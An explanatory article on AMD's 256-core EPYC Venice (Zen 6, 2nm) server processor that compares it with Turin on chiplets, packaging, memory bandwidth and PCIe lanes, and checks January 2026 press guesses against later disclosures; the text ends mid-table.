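# AMD EPYC Venice: the 2nm Zen 6 server processor shown at CES 2026

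## What a server processor is made of

EPYC Venice is the code name of the sixth generation of EPYC, the line of server processors that the American chip company AMD has sold since 2017. AMD showed the finished chip in January 2026 at CES, the yearly electronics trade fair in Las Vegas, as part of a rack-sized AI system called Helios. It launched the processor that July as the EPYC 9006 series. In its architecture paper for the series, AMD (2026) lists a maximum of 256 processor cores. The previous generation, code-named Turin, had at most 192. Most of AMD's claims about Venice compare it with Turin, so the examples here use Turin's numbers.

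### Cores, memory and connections

A core is the part of a processor that executes programs. Each Turin core can run two streams of instructions, called threads, at the same time, so a 192-core Turin can run 384 threads. While one thread waits for data, the other can use the idle circuits. The two threads share the core's arithmetic units and caches, so a second thread adds much less performance than a second core would.

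Clock speed is the number of cycles a core completes per second, measured in gigahertz (GHz). How much work a core does depends on its clock speed and on how many instructions it finishes per cycle (IPC). AMD lists three clock speeds for the 192-core EPYC 9965: a base clock of 2.25 GHz, a boost of 3.35 GHz with all cores busy, and a maximum boost of 3.7 GHz. The datasheet for the series defines maximum boost as the highest frequency any single core can reach under normal conditions, so multiplying 3.7 GHz by 192 overstates what the whole chip can do.

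Main memory is so slow that a core can sit idle for hundreds of cycles while it waits for data. Caches are small, fast memories on the processor that avoid most of these waits. In its white paper on the Turin architecture, AMD (2025) describes three levels of cache. Each core has its own 48 KB first-level data cache and 1 MB second-level cache (L2), and shares a 32 MB third-level cache (L3) with the other cores on its piece of silicon. AMD advertises the L3 total as the processor's cache figure.

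Data that isn't in a cache must come through a memory channel, one of several independent paths between the processor and the memory modules. Turin has 12 channels, each of which can make 6,400 million transfers per second of 8 bytes each. Multiplying 12 × 6.4 × 8 gives the 614 GB/s that AMD states as the theoretical peak. The cores share this bandwidth, so each has 4.8 GB/s when 128 are busy and 3.2 GB/s when 192 are. Adding cores therefore reduces the bandwidth available to each one unless the processor also gets more channels or faster ones.

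PCIe lanes connect the processor to everything else, including network cards, storage drives and accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in an AI server. A device can use one lane or a group of up to 16. Turin has 128 fifth-generation PCIe lanes. AMD's datasheet lists 160 for most models, which is the total for a server with two processors. Each processor sits in a socket, the mount that holds it on the circuit board (Turin's is called SP5). In a two-socket server, some lanes connect the processors to each other. If each processor uses 48 of its 128 lanes for this, 80 remain on each, for a total of 160.

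### Why AMD builds with chiplets

A Turin processor consists of several dies, which are separate pieces of silicon. In a second architecture document, AMD (2025) describes compute dies surrounding a central I/O die. The compute dies, or compute chiplets (which AMD abbreviates as CCDs), hold the cores and the L3 cache. The I/O die holds the memory controllers and the PCIe connections, and links the chiplets to one another through an interconnect AMD calls Infinity Fabric.

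Chipmakers usually split a chip this way to improve yield, the share of dies that work. Every silicon wafer has flaws, and a flaw in a large die wastes more silicon than a flaw in a small one. For the first EPYC generation, a single 32-core die would have measured 777 square millimetres, according to a paper by AMD's engineers quoted in The Next Platform. AMD instead built four dies of 213 square millimetres each. They used about 10 percent more silicon in total, 852 square millimetres, because each die needed extra circuits to connect to the rest, but AMD estimated that the design cost 59 percent as much as the single-die version.

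The formula behind such estimates is short. Murrill (2024), in *Thinking Small to Think Big*, gives it as

yield = (1 + A × D)^(−n)

where A is the area of the die, D the number of defects per unit of area and n a factor for the complexity of the manufacturing process. Take D as 0.1 defects per square centimetre and n as 1, values picked only to keep the arithmetic easy. The 777 mm² die then works 56 percent of the time and the 213 mm² die 82 percent.

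The saving comes from testing each chiplet before assembly and throwing away only the bad ones. Four untested small dies would all work only 46 percent of the time, which is worse than the one big die. The 0.59 figure is AMD's own estimate, from internal data on a mature process. A young process usually has more defects, which by the same formula favours small dies even more.

Chiplets also let AMD mix manufacturing processes. Turin's compute chiplets use 4nm and 3nm processes, while its I/O die stays on the older 6nm process from the previous generation. AMD argues that compute and I/O circuits develop on different timelines, and that sending a signal out of the package to a memory module takes more energy than doing a calculation inside it. The I/O die therefore benefits less from the smallest transistors. Separate dies let AMD move the cores to a new process without redesigning everything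 around them.

The third benefit is reuse. AMD covers 8 to 192 cores with two kinds of compute chiplet and one I/O die. It can also switch off cores on a chiplet and keep the cache, as XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 "Venice" to 256 Cores* points out. The extreme case in Turin is the EPYC 9175F, which has 16 chiplets with one active core on each, giving it 512 MB of L3 for 16 cores. The L3 total is therefore a useful clue to how many chiplets a model has. Every Turin chiplet carries 32 MB, so 384 MB means 12 chiplets, however many cores are active.

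Dividing a processor into chiplets adds delay and uses more power, because signals between dies travel further than signals within one. In a white paper on chiplets, AMD (2024) acknowledges that packaging can lower the yield of the finished product and that placing chiplets together raises the power per unit of area. The first EPYC also had uneven memory delays, because each compute die had its own memory controllers and a core had to fetch some of its data through a neighbouring die. AMD made the delays much more even in the second generation by moving the controllers to a central I/O die, and it has kept that arrangement since.

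### What "2nm" measures

Names such as 4nm, 3nm and 2nm identify a process node, meaning a generation of manufacturing technology, and are no longer actual lengths. Samuel K. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that until the mid-1990s the number matched both the length of a transistor's gate, which switches the current, and half the spacing between neighbouring wires. Each generation made both about 30 percent smaller. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly a half, twice as many transistors fitted into the same area.

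Then chipmakers began to shrink the gate faster than the rest, and the node number no longer matched the gate length. Transistors of the 130nm node had 70nm gates. At Intel's 22nm node in 2011, the gates were longer than the node number, at 26nm, and half the spacing between wires was 40nm. Moore reports a proposal to describe nodes by the spacing between gates and the spacing between wires instead. For the 5nm node, those are 48nm and 36nm.

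According to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, "2nm" can also refer to three different geometries, because Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC do not standardise the relevant dimensions.

Process names indicate order within one manufacturer's range. TSMC's 2nm process comes after its 3nm process and improves on it, but the names don't indicate by how much. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) reports TSMC's figures for the improvement as 24 to 35 percent less power or 15 percent more performance. Transistor density is 1.15 times as high, whereas it would be 2.25 times as high if 3nm and 2nm were actual lengths.

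### Full cores, compact cores and the Turin range

AMD makes two versions of each recent core. The full version, Zen 5 in Turin, is laid out for high clock speeds. The compact version, Zen 5c, has the same register-transfer logic (the engineers' description of what the circuit does in each cycle), so it runs the same programs. It takes up less space, so a chiplet fits 16 compact cores instead of 8 full ones. However, the compact core has a lower top clock speed and, in Turin, half the L3 cache per core, because 16 cores share the same 32 MB.

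AMD's datasheet allows a fairly direct comparison because Turin has a 128-core model of each kind. The table lists both models, along with the 192-core model and a 64-core model that AMD recommends for servers full of accelerators.

| Model | Cores and type | Threads | Compute chiplets | Base / maximum clock | L3 cache | Power rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9965 | 192 compact | 384 | 12 | 2.25 / 3.7 GHz | 384 MB | 500 W |
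| EPYC 9755 | 128 full | 256 | 16 | 2.7 / 4.1 GHz | 512 MB | 500 W |
| EPYC 9745 | 128 compact | 256 | 8 | 2.4 / 3.7 GHz | 256 MB | 400 W |
| EPYC 9575F | 64 full | 128 | 8 | 3.3 / 5.0 GHz | 256 MB | 400 W |

At 128 cores, the compact version uses half as many chiplets as the full version and 100 watts less power. Its clock speed is about a tenth lower, and it has half the cache. Part of the power saving comes from the manufacturing process rather than the layout, because the compact chiplets are made on the newer 3nm process and the full ones on 4nm.

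No single "Turin" model has both the most cores and the most L3 cache. The model with the most cores, 192, has 384 MB of L3, while the largest L3, 512 MB, comes with 128 cores (or with 16 in the unusual 9175F). Comparisons of a new processor's core count and cache with Turin's may therefore refer to two different chips. Both top models are rated at 500 watts, the highest in the range, a figure that server makers use to size the cooling. The whole series, launched in October 2024 (AMD, 2024), supports 12 channels of DDR5 memory, the current standard type, at up to 6,400 million transfers per second, with up to 6 TB per socket.

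### What SPECrate measures

Core counts and clock speeds alone do not determine a processor's performance, so AMD and its rivals usually quote a benchmark. The most important one for Venice is SPECrate, from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit whose members include hardware and software vendors, universities and researchers. SPEC's overview of the 2017 edition lists ten programs in the integer suite, which mainly tests whole-number arithmetic and logic (SPEC, 2024). The programs include a Perl interpreter, a C compiler, a video compressor and a chess engine.

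SPEC offers two ways of running such programs. SPECspeed runs one copy of each and measures how soon it finishes. SPECrate runs many copies at once, as many as the tester chooses, and measures how much work the machine completes per unit of time. The score for each program is

number of copies × (time on a reference machine ÷ time on the tested machine)

and the overall result is the geometric mean across the suite. In SPEC's own example the reference machine needed 1,592 seconds for one copy of the Perl program. The tested machine ran eight copies side by side in about 542 seconds, and so scored 23.5.

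Two imaginary processors run a program that takes 1,000 seconds on the reference machine. The first has 4 cores, each of which finishes a copy in 100 seconds, so it scores 4 × 1,000 ÷ 100, or 40. The second has 8 cores that run at 80 percent of the speed, so each copy takes 125 seconds and the processor scores 8 × 1,000 ÷ 125, or 64. The second processor has 1.6 times the throughput of the first, but takes 25 percent longer to finish any one copy.

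The 1.6 figure matters most to a cloud company that rents out cores to thousands of customers, while the 25 percent figure matters most for a single long calculation that cannot spread over several cores.

The example assumes that the cores do not slow each other down. But they share L3 cache and memory channels, so programs that use memory heavily gain less from extra cores. Of Turin's two top models, the 192-core chip has 1.5 times the cores of the 128-core chip and 83 percent of its base clock, so the same calculation gives it 1.25 times the throughput. This estimate is rough because neither chip normally runs at its base clock and the 192-core chip has less cache and memory bandwidth per core.

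The two kinds of score can rank the same systems differently. ServeTheHome ran the programs of the newer 2026 edition on AMD, Intel and Nvidia systems, first as single copies and then with enough copies to fill every core or thread. In the second run, the AMD system, which has Zen 5 cores, moved ahead of the other two in both the integer and floating-point tests.

A SPECrate score measures a whole system, including its memory and compiler as well as its processor. A server with two processors will score roughly twice as much as the same server with one. The 2026 suite has 14 integer programs in its rate version and uses a different reference machine from the 2017 suite, and SPEC states that no formula converts scores between the two. SPEC retired the 2017 suite on November 17, 2026, after AMD made its first claims for Venice, so published figures for the chip can come from either suite. Companies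 may also publish estimated scores if they clearly mark them as estimates.

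## What AMD showed in January 2026

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, spent about a minute on Venice in her opening keynote at CES on the evening of January 5, 2026. Her theme was AI, and much of the keynote covered PCs, health care, robots and space travel, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD CES 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026).

Su presented the processor as one component of Helios. A complete Helios rack, a double-width cabinet weighing nearly 7,000 pounds (about 3.2 tonnes), stood on the stage beside one of its compute trays. Each tray carries four AMD MI455X accelerators, one Venice processor and several networking chips, all liquid-cooled. Su held up an MI455X and then a Venice.

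According to Rev's keynote transcript, *AMD at CES 2026*, Su said that Venice uses 2nm technology and has up to 256 Zen 6 cores. She also said AMD had "doubled the memory and GPU bandwidth from our prior generation" so that the processor could supply the accelerators with data at full speed. The memory increase was more than double, since AMD had already announced 1.6 TB/s for Venice, which is 2.6 times Turin's 614 GB/s. Su also promised more performance, better efficiency and a lower total cost of ownership, but gave no figures for any of them.

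AMD's (2026) press release from the same day has even less about the processor. It names Venice as the CPU in Helios but gives no core count or performance figures.

### What AMD had already announced

ServeTheHome's *AMD’s EPYC Venice, Instinct MI455X, & Helios Hardware On Display* (2026) pointed out that AMD gave no new specifications for Venice at the show. The manufacturing process, core count and memory bandwidth had all been public since 2025.

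On April 14, 2025, AMD announced that Venice was the first high-performance computing product to be taped out and brought up on N2, TSMC's 2nm process. Tape-out is when the designers send the finished design to the factory, and bring-up is when engineers switch on the first samples and check that they work. TechRadar's *Take a peek at what AMD's next generation Venice Zen 6 EPYC* included a photograph of Su and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, holding a single compute die. The photograph didn't show how AMD would arrange the whole processor.

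AMD gave the main numbers later, at its Advancing AI event, described in a release of June 12, 2025 (AMD, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD EPYC Venice boasts 256 cores and bandwidth galore*, the company promised up to 256 cores, 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth per socket and up to 70 percent more performance than Turin. AMD did not say which workloads the 70 percent figure was based on.

AMD repeated the performance claim at its financial analyst day in November 2025. ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC Venice 2026 with 1.3x Thread Density and 1.7x Performance* reports the figures from that day as 1.7 times the performance and efficiency and more than 1.3 times the thread density. That autumn AMD also revealed that Venice would use 2.5D packaging, which joins dies with much finer wires than those in earlier EPYC processors.

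### What the press added

Some of the figures associated with the CES showing came from news articles. On the evening of the keynote, Wccftech's *AMD CEO Shows Off Worlds First 2nm Chips* (2026) credited Venice with over 70 percent more performance and efficiency and over 30 percent more thread density. The article also described a standard version with 192 cores, identified some small dies on the package as management controllers, and said AMD's 2nm chips were "now in production".

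Su said none of this when she presented Venice, and it isn't in the press release either. AMD gave the performance and density figures the year before. When Su showed the two chips, she mentioned 70 percent as the MI455X's increase in transistors over its predecessor. AMD did not announce the 192-core version at CES or include it in the range it launched in July.

The Wccftech article has other errors, which are a reason for caution about its unsourced details. It says the Helios rack has four accelerators and one Venice processor, but that is the content of a single tray, and the rack has 18 trays. It also says the MI455X has 16 memory stacks, while ServeTheHome reports 12.

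### Measuring the dies from a photograph

AMD showed Venice without the metal lid that normally spreads a server processor's heat and hides its dies. Good photographs therefore show two large I/O dies in the middle of the package and eight compute dies along their sides. Turin has one I/O die and up to 16 compute dies.

Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* (2026), an article from a site that specialises in chip analysis, estimated each compute die at about 165 mm² and each I/O die at about 353 mm². The total is

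8 × 165 + 2 × 353 = 1,320 + 706 = 2,026 mm²

AMD could not have made Venice as one die, because the lithography machines that print advanced chips expose a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², at a time. The "2nm" label applies only to the compute dies. The rest, about 35 percent of the silicon that Su held up, uses an older process.

To measure a die this way, an observer needs a photograph taken from straight above and one length in it that is already known, such as the side of the package. Suppose that side is 75 mm long and spans 3,000 pixels. Each pixel then stands for 0.025 mm. A die of 400 by 660 pixels measures 10 by 16.5 mm, which makes 165 mm². (These are round numbers for illustration, not Venice's real dimensions.)

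If the scale is off by 3 percent, both sides of the die are off by 3 percent and the area by about 6 percent. A tilted camera shortens one direction more than the other. Edges are also hard to locate where dies sit close together, and on a die 10 mm wide, misplacing one edge by half a millimetre changes the area by 5 percent.

A second set of estimates, in Mujtaba's *AMD EPYC Venice “Zen 6C” CPU Die Size Analyzed*, puts the compute die at around 155 mm², the I/O die at around 375 mm² and the total at 1,990 mm². That total is within 2 percent of the Chips and Cheese figure, but partly by luck, because the estimates for the individual dies differ by about 6 percent in opposite directions. A wrong scale would have made all the dies too large or all of them too small, so the differences probably come from where each observer drew the edges. Wccftech gives a third figure for the compute die, 156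 mm², but it also published Mujtaba's article, so the two may not be independent. These estimates support no more precision than about 160 mm² for a compute die and 360 mm² for an I/O die, each give or take several percent.

That is still good enough for some comparisons with Turin:

| | Turin, compact cores | Venice, 256 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | about 85 mm² | 155 to 165 mm² |
| Cores per compute die | 16 | 32 |
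| Area per core, with its share of the die | 5.3 mm² | 4.8 to 5.2 mm² |
| L3 cache per core | 2 MB | 4 MB |
| Total area of I/O dies | 400 to 426 mm² | 706 to 750 mm² |

Venice has twice as much cache per core as Turin's 3nm chiplets, yet uses slightly less area per core. Chips and Cheese understated this change because it gave the 3nm Zen 5 core's cache as 4 MB instead of 2 MB.

The I/O area grew by about three quarters according to each observer's figures. Venice's I/O dies have to support 16 memory channels, up from 12, and faster connections to other devices.

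### The hidden wiring and the eight small dies

A photograph shows only the top layer of a chip. On the MI455X, AMD stacks compute dies on larger base dies. Chips and Cheese could not see the boundaries between the compute dies, so it could say only that each was no larger than about 180 mm². Venice's main dies are easier to measure because they lie side by side, but the wires between them run underneath, where a photograph can't show them.

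Since the second EPYC generation, AMD had run those wires through the substrate, the organic board that carries the dies. Wires in a substrate are fairly coarse, which limits how many fit along the edge of a die. On the bare Venice, the compute dies sit much closer to the I/O dies than before. Observers took this as a sign of the finer wiring AMD had announced in November, but could not tell which kind it was.

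ServeTheHome left open whether AMD had placed all the dies on an interposer, a large sheet of silicon with fine wires in it, or used a fan-out, which spreads the connections through thin layers of wiring without such a sheet. An interposer for Venice would need an area of more than 2,000 mm². heise online's *AMD shows huge chip constructs Epyc Venice and Instinct MI455X* gives bridges, small connecting pieces that lie only where two dies meet, as a likely third method.

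Four months later, in a May 21, 2026 announcement about its investments in Taiwan, AMD (2026) named the method as Elevated Fanout Bridge (EFB). Converge Digest explains that the small bridges greatly reduce the amount of specialised silicon in the package while keeping the paths between neighbouring dies short, which saves power.

The purpose of the eight small dies next to the I/O dies, four on each side of the package, was less clear. Chips and Cheese suggested that they could be structural silicon, which has no circuits and gives the package mechanical support, or that they could hold deep trench capacitors, which store charge close to the processor and steady the voltage when many cores start working at once. heise online also considered capacitors, along with signal routing and external connections. Wccftech described the dies as management controllers and was the only one of the three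 to present its explanation as fact.

The appearance of the dies doesn't show which of these is right. When AMD put pictures of the chip on banners in San Francisco shortly before the July launch, *AMD just unveiled a 256-core Zen 6 CPU* (Temsamani, 2026) still referred only to "other supporting parts". AMD's keynote slides for the launch don't mention them.

### How the January guesses turned out

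The banners confirmed the general layout of eight compute dies around two I/O dies. AMD's launch material and the coverage of it established most of the other details.

| January statement | Made or reported by | What AMD disclosed later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 cores on each of eight compute dies | Chips and Cheese | The same | Right |
| 4 MB of L3 cache per core | Chips and Cheese | 128 MB per die, 1,024 MB in total | Right |
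| Compact Zen 6c cores in the 256-core model | Wccftech | Zen 6c | Right |
| Bridges under the dies | heise online | Elevated Fanout Bridge | Right |
| A smaller version with eight memory channels | heise online | The SP8 models | Right |
| I/O dies on 3nm | heise online | 6nm | Wrong |
| 700 to 1,400 watts | heise online, as a rumour | 600 watts for the top model | Wrong |
| A standard version with 192 cores | Wccftech | Full Zen 6 cores only up to 96 | Wrong |
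| Chips "now in production" | Wccftech | Production ramp announced in May | Early |
| Small dies are management controllers | Wccftech | Not mentioned in the July slides | Open |

The table makes the core type look clearer than it was in January. Su called them simply Zen 6 cores, and heise online wrote that it was unclear whether the chip used the full or the compact version. In July, Tom's Hardware reported that the 32-core die uses Zen 6c. According to XPU.pub, models with the full Zen 6 core have at most 96 cores, down from 128 in Turin.

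Observers disagreed most about the manufacturing process of the I/O dies, which a photograph of the package can't reveal. heise online put them on 3nm, a personal blog post of January 6, *AMD Reworks EPYC Venice Packaging With Zen 6 for Denser AI Racks* (2026), put them on 4nm, and Mujtaba put them on 6nm. In its July keynote slides, AMD (2026) gives the process for Venice as "2nm | 6nm", without labels for the two numbers. The compute dies are on 2nm, which leaves 6nm for the I/O dies. Mujtaba was right, and his guess required the least change from Turin, whose I/O die already used 6nm.

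StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) lists the power of the 256-core EPYC 9996 as 600 watts, 100 watts more than Turin's top models. Mujtaba's table had earlier listed about 600 watts. The rumour heise online passed on gave a range whose upper end was twice its lower end, but the real figure still fell outside it.

Chips and Cheese also expected Venice-X, a variant AMD had named at CES, to use V-Cache, AMD's method of stacking an extra cache die on a compute die to enlarge the L3. The site estimated that if AMD applied this to the 32-core dies in the usual proportion, each would have 384 MB, and the processor's eight dies would have 3 GB in total. AMD did choose V-Cache, but for the full-core version. According to StorageReview, Venice-X will have up to 96 cores and 1,152 MB of L3, a little over a third of that estimate. It is due in the second half of 2027.

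The statement about production is harder to judge. Su held a working sample in January, but a factory makes samples well before it makes a chip in volume. AMD (2026) announced only on May 21 that it had begun to ramp up production of Venice at TSMC in Taiwan.

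## The 256-core EPYC 9996: chiplets, package, memory and connections

AMD launched the 256-core version of Venice as the EPYC 9996, the largest model in the range. It has eight compute chiplets, each with 32 compact Zen 6c cores and 128 MB of L3 cache, so the totals are

8 × 32 = 256 cores

8 × 128 MB = 1,024 MB of L3 cache

With two threads per core, the chip runs up to 512 threads at once. AMD's product page lists a base clock of 2.55 GHz, a maximum boost of 4.1 GHz and a power rating of 600 watts. The table compares it with the 192-core EPYC 9965, the Turin model with the most cores.

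| | EPYC 9965 (Turin) | EPYC 9996 (Venice) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute chiplets | 12 | 8 |
| Cores per chiplet | 16 | 32 |
| Cores / threads | 192 / 384 | 256 / 512 |
| L3 cache per chiplet | 32 MB | 128 MB |
| L3 cache in total | 384 MB | 1,024 MB |
| Base / maximum clock | 2.25 / 3.7 GHz | 2.55 / 4.1 GHz |
| Power rating | 500 W | 600 W |
| I/O dies | 1 | 2 |
| Memory channels | 12 | 16 |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 614 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |

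The 1,024 MB of L3 cache works as eight separate pools of 128 MB, because a core can store data only in the L3 of its own chiplet. A program on a single core can therefore use up to 128 MB if the other 31 cores on the chiplet aren't using the space. On the EPYC 9965, the limit is 32 MB.

AMD raised the power rating by 20 percent and the number of cores by 33 percent, so the rated power per core fell from 2.6 to 2.3 watts. Turin's 500 watts is a thermal design power (TDP), while the 600 watts is what AMD now calls Default CPU Power, the total that the compute and I/O dies consume at the stated performance. AMD says either rating can be used to compare processors. Customers with less cooling can choose the EPYC 9956, which also has 256 cores but is rated at 400 watts.

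StorageReview describes three new power controls. The first combines the power budgets of the processor and its memory modules, and gives more power to whichever the current program needs more. The second caps power at light loads, which makes a server's consumption easier to predict but gives up some of the extra speed that lightly loaded processors usually reach. The third lets an operator keep some cores at a high clock speed for urgent work while the rest handle background jobs more slowly.

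The largest Venice has up to 203 billion transistors, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores*. The MI455X accelerator that Su held up beside it in January has 320 billion. Observers measured about 2,000 mm² of silicon in Venice, so its average density is roughly 100 million transistors per mm². The 2nm compute dies are well above that average, and the 6nm I/O dies are well below it.

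### Denser wiring between the dies

In its overview of the Turin architecture, AMD describes a dedicated link from each compute chiplet to the I/O die. A link's bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the data rate of each wire. Turin's substrate wires are coarse, so few fit along the edge of a die and each must carry data very fast.

To send data over a wire at high speed, a circuit on the sending die must pack many slow parallel signals into one fast stream, and a circuit on the receiving die must unpack them. Both steps delay every request for memory. The fast circuits also use power, as does driving a signal along a wire several millimetres or centimetres long.

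A small piece of silicon under the edges of two dies can hold much finer wires, because chipmakers print them with the same kind of equipment they use for chips. In an invented example, a link of 100 wires at 20 gigabits per second each has a bandwidth of 2,000 gigabits, or 250 gigabytes, per second. A link of 1,000 wires reaches the same bandwidth at only 2 gigabits per second each, and at that speed it needs little or no packing and unpacking. Raising the rate to 4 gigabits per second would double the bandwidth, and each wire would still be slow.

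Fine wires have high resistance, so signals weaken quickly and the dies have to sit almost edge to edge. In the largest Turin models, some compute chiplets sit in an outer row and connect to the I/O die through longer wires that run past the inner chiplets. In Venice, every compute chiplet has to sit directly beside an I/O die. That is probably one reason AMD chose eight large chiplets over 16 smaller ones.

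The memory figures show how much more a link in Venice has to carry. If all chiplets draw equally on the full memory bandwidth, each one receives

Turin: 614 GB/s ÷ 12 = 51 GB/s

Venice: 1,638 GB/s ÷ 8 = 205 GB/s

Each link therefore needs four times the bandwidth for the cores to use everything the memory supplies. With substrate wiring, AMD would have had to fit many more wires along the edge of each chiplet or run them much faster.

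AMD confirmed in May 2026 that it connects Venice's dies with Elevated Fanout Bridge (EFB). The bridge is "elevated" because it sits on top of the substrate, whereas some rival methods need a cavity cut into the substrate. AMD had already used EFB in the MI250X accelerator in 2021. Chips and Cheese had written in January that Venice's packaging looked similar to that of the MI250X or Strix Halo, a laptop processor whose dies AMD connects without bridges, so the MI250X comparison was right.

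AMD developed the Venice version of EFB with the Taiwanese packaging companies ASE and SPIL, which build it on round wafers. AMD also qualified a version built on rectangular panels with a third company, PTI. Rectangular packages waste less space on a panel than on a wafer, which should make them cheaper. DIGITIMES describes the effort as a push for an alternative to CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging. Converge Digest lists independence from a single packaging supplier among EFB's advantages.

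AMD said in May that EFB increases bandwidth and improves power efficiency, but gave no figures. The fourfold increase calculated above is what the memory system requires, and the links' actual capacity may be higher or lower.

### Two I/O dies instead of one

Each of the two I/O dies has memory controllers, PCIe and CXL connections, Infinity Fabric links and a secure processor, according to details from leaked platform slides that Wccftech published in 2025. The slides listed fourth-generation Infinity Fabric for Venice, but ServeTheHome reported that AMD said at its November 2025 analyst day that it would be the fifth generation.

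Manufacturing gives AMD good reasons to split the I/O circuits. Each I/O die measures about 360 mm², so a single die with the same circuits would need about 720 mm². The yield formula from the first section, with the same invented defect rate of 0.1 per square centimetre, gives

360 mm²: 1 ÷ (1 + 3.6 × 0.1) = 74 percent

720 mm²: 1 ÷ (1 + 7.2 × 0.1) = 58 percent

The 6nm process is mature and probably has fewer defects than that, which would narrow the gap. The shape of the package matters too, because eight compute dies that must all sit directly beside an I/O die need a long edge. A lithography machine can't expose a die longer than 33 mm, but two I/O dies together can be longer.

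The drawback is a longer path to some of the memory. If each I/O die controls eight of the 16 channels, a core must go through both dies to reach data on the farther eight. The first EPYC generation had a similar problem with four dies. Venice divides its memory controllers between only two, and the finer wiring saves some time on every transfer, so the added delay should be smaller.

Software settings also affect how often a core takes the longer path. For an AI test at the launch, AMD ran the 9996 in NPS1 (one node per socket) mode. The processor's memory then appears to software as a single region, and consecutive pieces of data go to all 16 channels in turn. This spreads the load evenly but sends about half of a core's requests to the farther die. The slides that Wccftech described also list modes that spread data over four or eight channels, which an operator can use to keep a program's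 data close to its cores.

### Memory bandwidth and MRDIMMs

Venice accepts two kinds of memory module, and its peak bandwidth depends on which kind the customer installs. With ordinary server modules, called RDIMMs, the rate is 8,000 million transfers per second (MT/s):

16 × 8 bytes × 8,000 million = 1,024 GB/s

With MRDIMMs it is 12,800 MT/s:

16 × 8 bytes × 12,800 million = 1,638 GB/s

AMD's "1.6 TB/s" is the second figure, so it depends on the more advanced modules. It is 2.67 times Turin's 614 GB/s, because Venice has 1.33 times as many channels and each runs at twice the rate. AMD rounds the ratio down to 2.6, and XPU.pub rounds it up to 2.7. Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump* gives only 576 GB/s for Turin, which is the bandwidth of 12 channels at 6,000 MT/s, but AMD rates Turin for 6,400 MT/s.

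An MRDIMM (multiplexed-rank DIMM) reaches its rate without faster memory chips. The chips on a module form groups called ranks, and each rank is wide enough to fill the 8-byte channel by itself. On an ordinary module with two ranks, the processor exchanges data with one of them at a time. An MRDIMM works as follows:

1. Both ranks read their data at the same time, each at 6,400 MT/s.
2. Buffer chips on the module collect 8 bytes from each rank.
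3. The buffers send the two pieces to the processor one after the other, in the time that a single transfer at 6,400 MT/s would take.

The channel therefore runs at 12,800 MT/s, while the memory chips run no faster than those in a Turin server and slower than those on an 8,000 MT/s module. An MRDIMM delivers more data per second, but the first piece doesn't arrive any sooner, and passing through the buffers adds a little delay. The buffers also add cost and use power.

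Intel already sells server processors that run MRDIMMs at 8,800 MT/s. AMD specifies modules that follow the standard set by JEDEC, the industry body for memory, so that customers can buy them from several makers. According to GIGABYTE, a server manufacturer, the 1.6 TB/s figure applies with one module per channel, or 16 modules per processor.

The table compares the bandwidth per core in Turin with that in Venice for both kinds of module.

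| Processor and memory | Peak bandwidth | Per core |
|---|---|---|
| Turin, 192 cores, 6,400 MT/s | 614 GB/s | 3.2 GB/s |
| Turin, 128 cores, 6,400 MT/s | 614 GB/s | 4.8 GB/s |
| Venice, 256 cores, 8,000 MT/s RDIMMs | 1,024 GB/s | 4.0 GB/s |
| Venice, 256 cores, 12,800 MT/s MRDIMMs | 1,638 GB/s | 6.4 GB/s |

Each Venice core has twice the memory bandwidth of a core in the 192-core Turin when the server uses MRDIMMs. With ordinary modules, it has 25 percent more than that Turin core but less than a core in the 128-core Turin. These are theoretical peaks, and real programs get less because memory chips regularly pause to refresh their contents and channels lose time switching between reading and writing.

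The benefit of the better modules depends on the program. StorageReview gives AMD's results for two scientific programs with each kind of memory, relative to the same Intel processor. With MRDIMMs, the score for GROMACS, which simulates the movement of molecules, rises from 2.81 to 3.13 (11 percent), and the score for WRF, a weather model, rises from 2.25 to 2.90 (29 percent). Bandwidth rose by 60 percent in both cases, so something other than memory also limited the two programs.

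AMD based its SPECrate estimate for the 9996 on 12,800 MT/s MRDIMMs but ran the video encoding and Redis database tests with 8,000 MT/s RDIMMs. A buyer who chooses the cheaper RDIMMs can therefore expect the Redis result but perhaps not the full SPECrate result.

### PCIe 6 and the number of lanes

Venice is the first server processor with the sixth generation of PCIe, which carries 64 gigabits per second on each lane in each direction, twice as much as the fifth. A 16-lane connection, the usual width for an accelerator, can therefore move

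16 × 64 ÷ 8 = 128 GB/s

each way, up from 64 GB/s. These figures leave out a small loss to error correction and addressing.

PCIe 6 sends the same number of electrical signals per second on each lane as PCIe 5, but each signal carries two bits instead of one because it can have four voltage levels rather than two. The four levels are closer together, so electrical noise can more easily turn one into another. PCIe 6 therefore sends data in fixed-size packets with extra bits that let the receiver correct most errors without asking for the data again.

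The EPYC 9996 has 96 PCIe lanes. AMD's product page lists "PCIe 6.0 x96", and AMD gives the same figure for the 192-core EPYC 9966. XPU.pub also gives 96 lanes for SP7, the larger of the two Venice sockets, and 128 for the smaller SP8. Other published lane counts for Venice go as high as 160, and Tom's Hardware and StorageReview both give 128 for a single processor on SP7.

The other lane counts are for different servers. According to Wccftech's leaked slides, a server has 96 lanes with one SP7 processor and 128 with two. Two processors have 192 lanes in total, so the difference of 64 suggests that each uses 32 to communicate with the other. The slides' SP8 figures, 128 lanes with one processor and 192 with two, also leave 32 for each. According to StorageReview, some two-socket AI servers have 160 usable lanes because their makers give up part of the connection between the processors. By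 the same arithmetic, each processor in such a server keeps 16 lanes for the other.

The slides also list eight slower PCIe 4 lanes for each processor. Server makers typically use such lanes for small devices like the drive that holds the operating system.

AMD advertises up to twice the I/O bandwidth of Turin and bases this on the rate per lane. For a whole server the gain is usually smaller, because Venice has fewer lanes:

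| Server | Lanes for devices | Total in each direction | Gain over Turin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Turin | 128 (PCIe 5) | 512 GB/s | |
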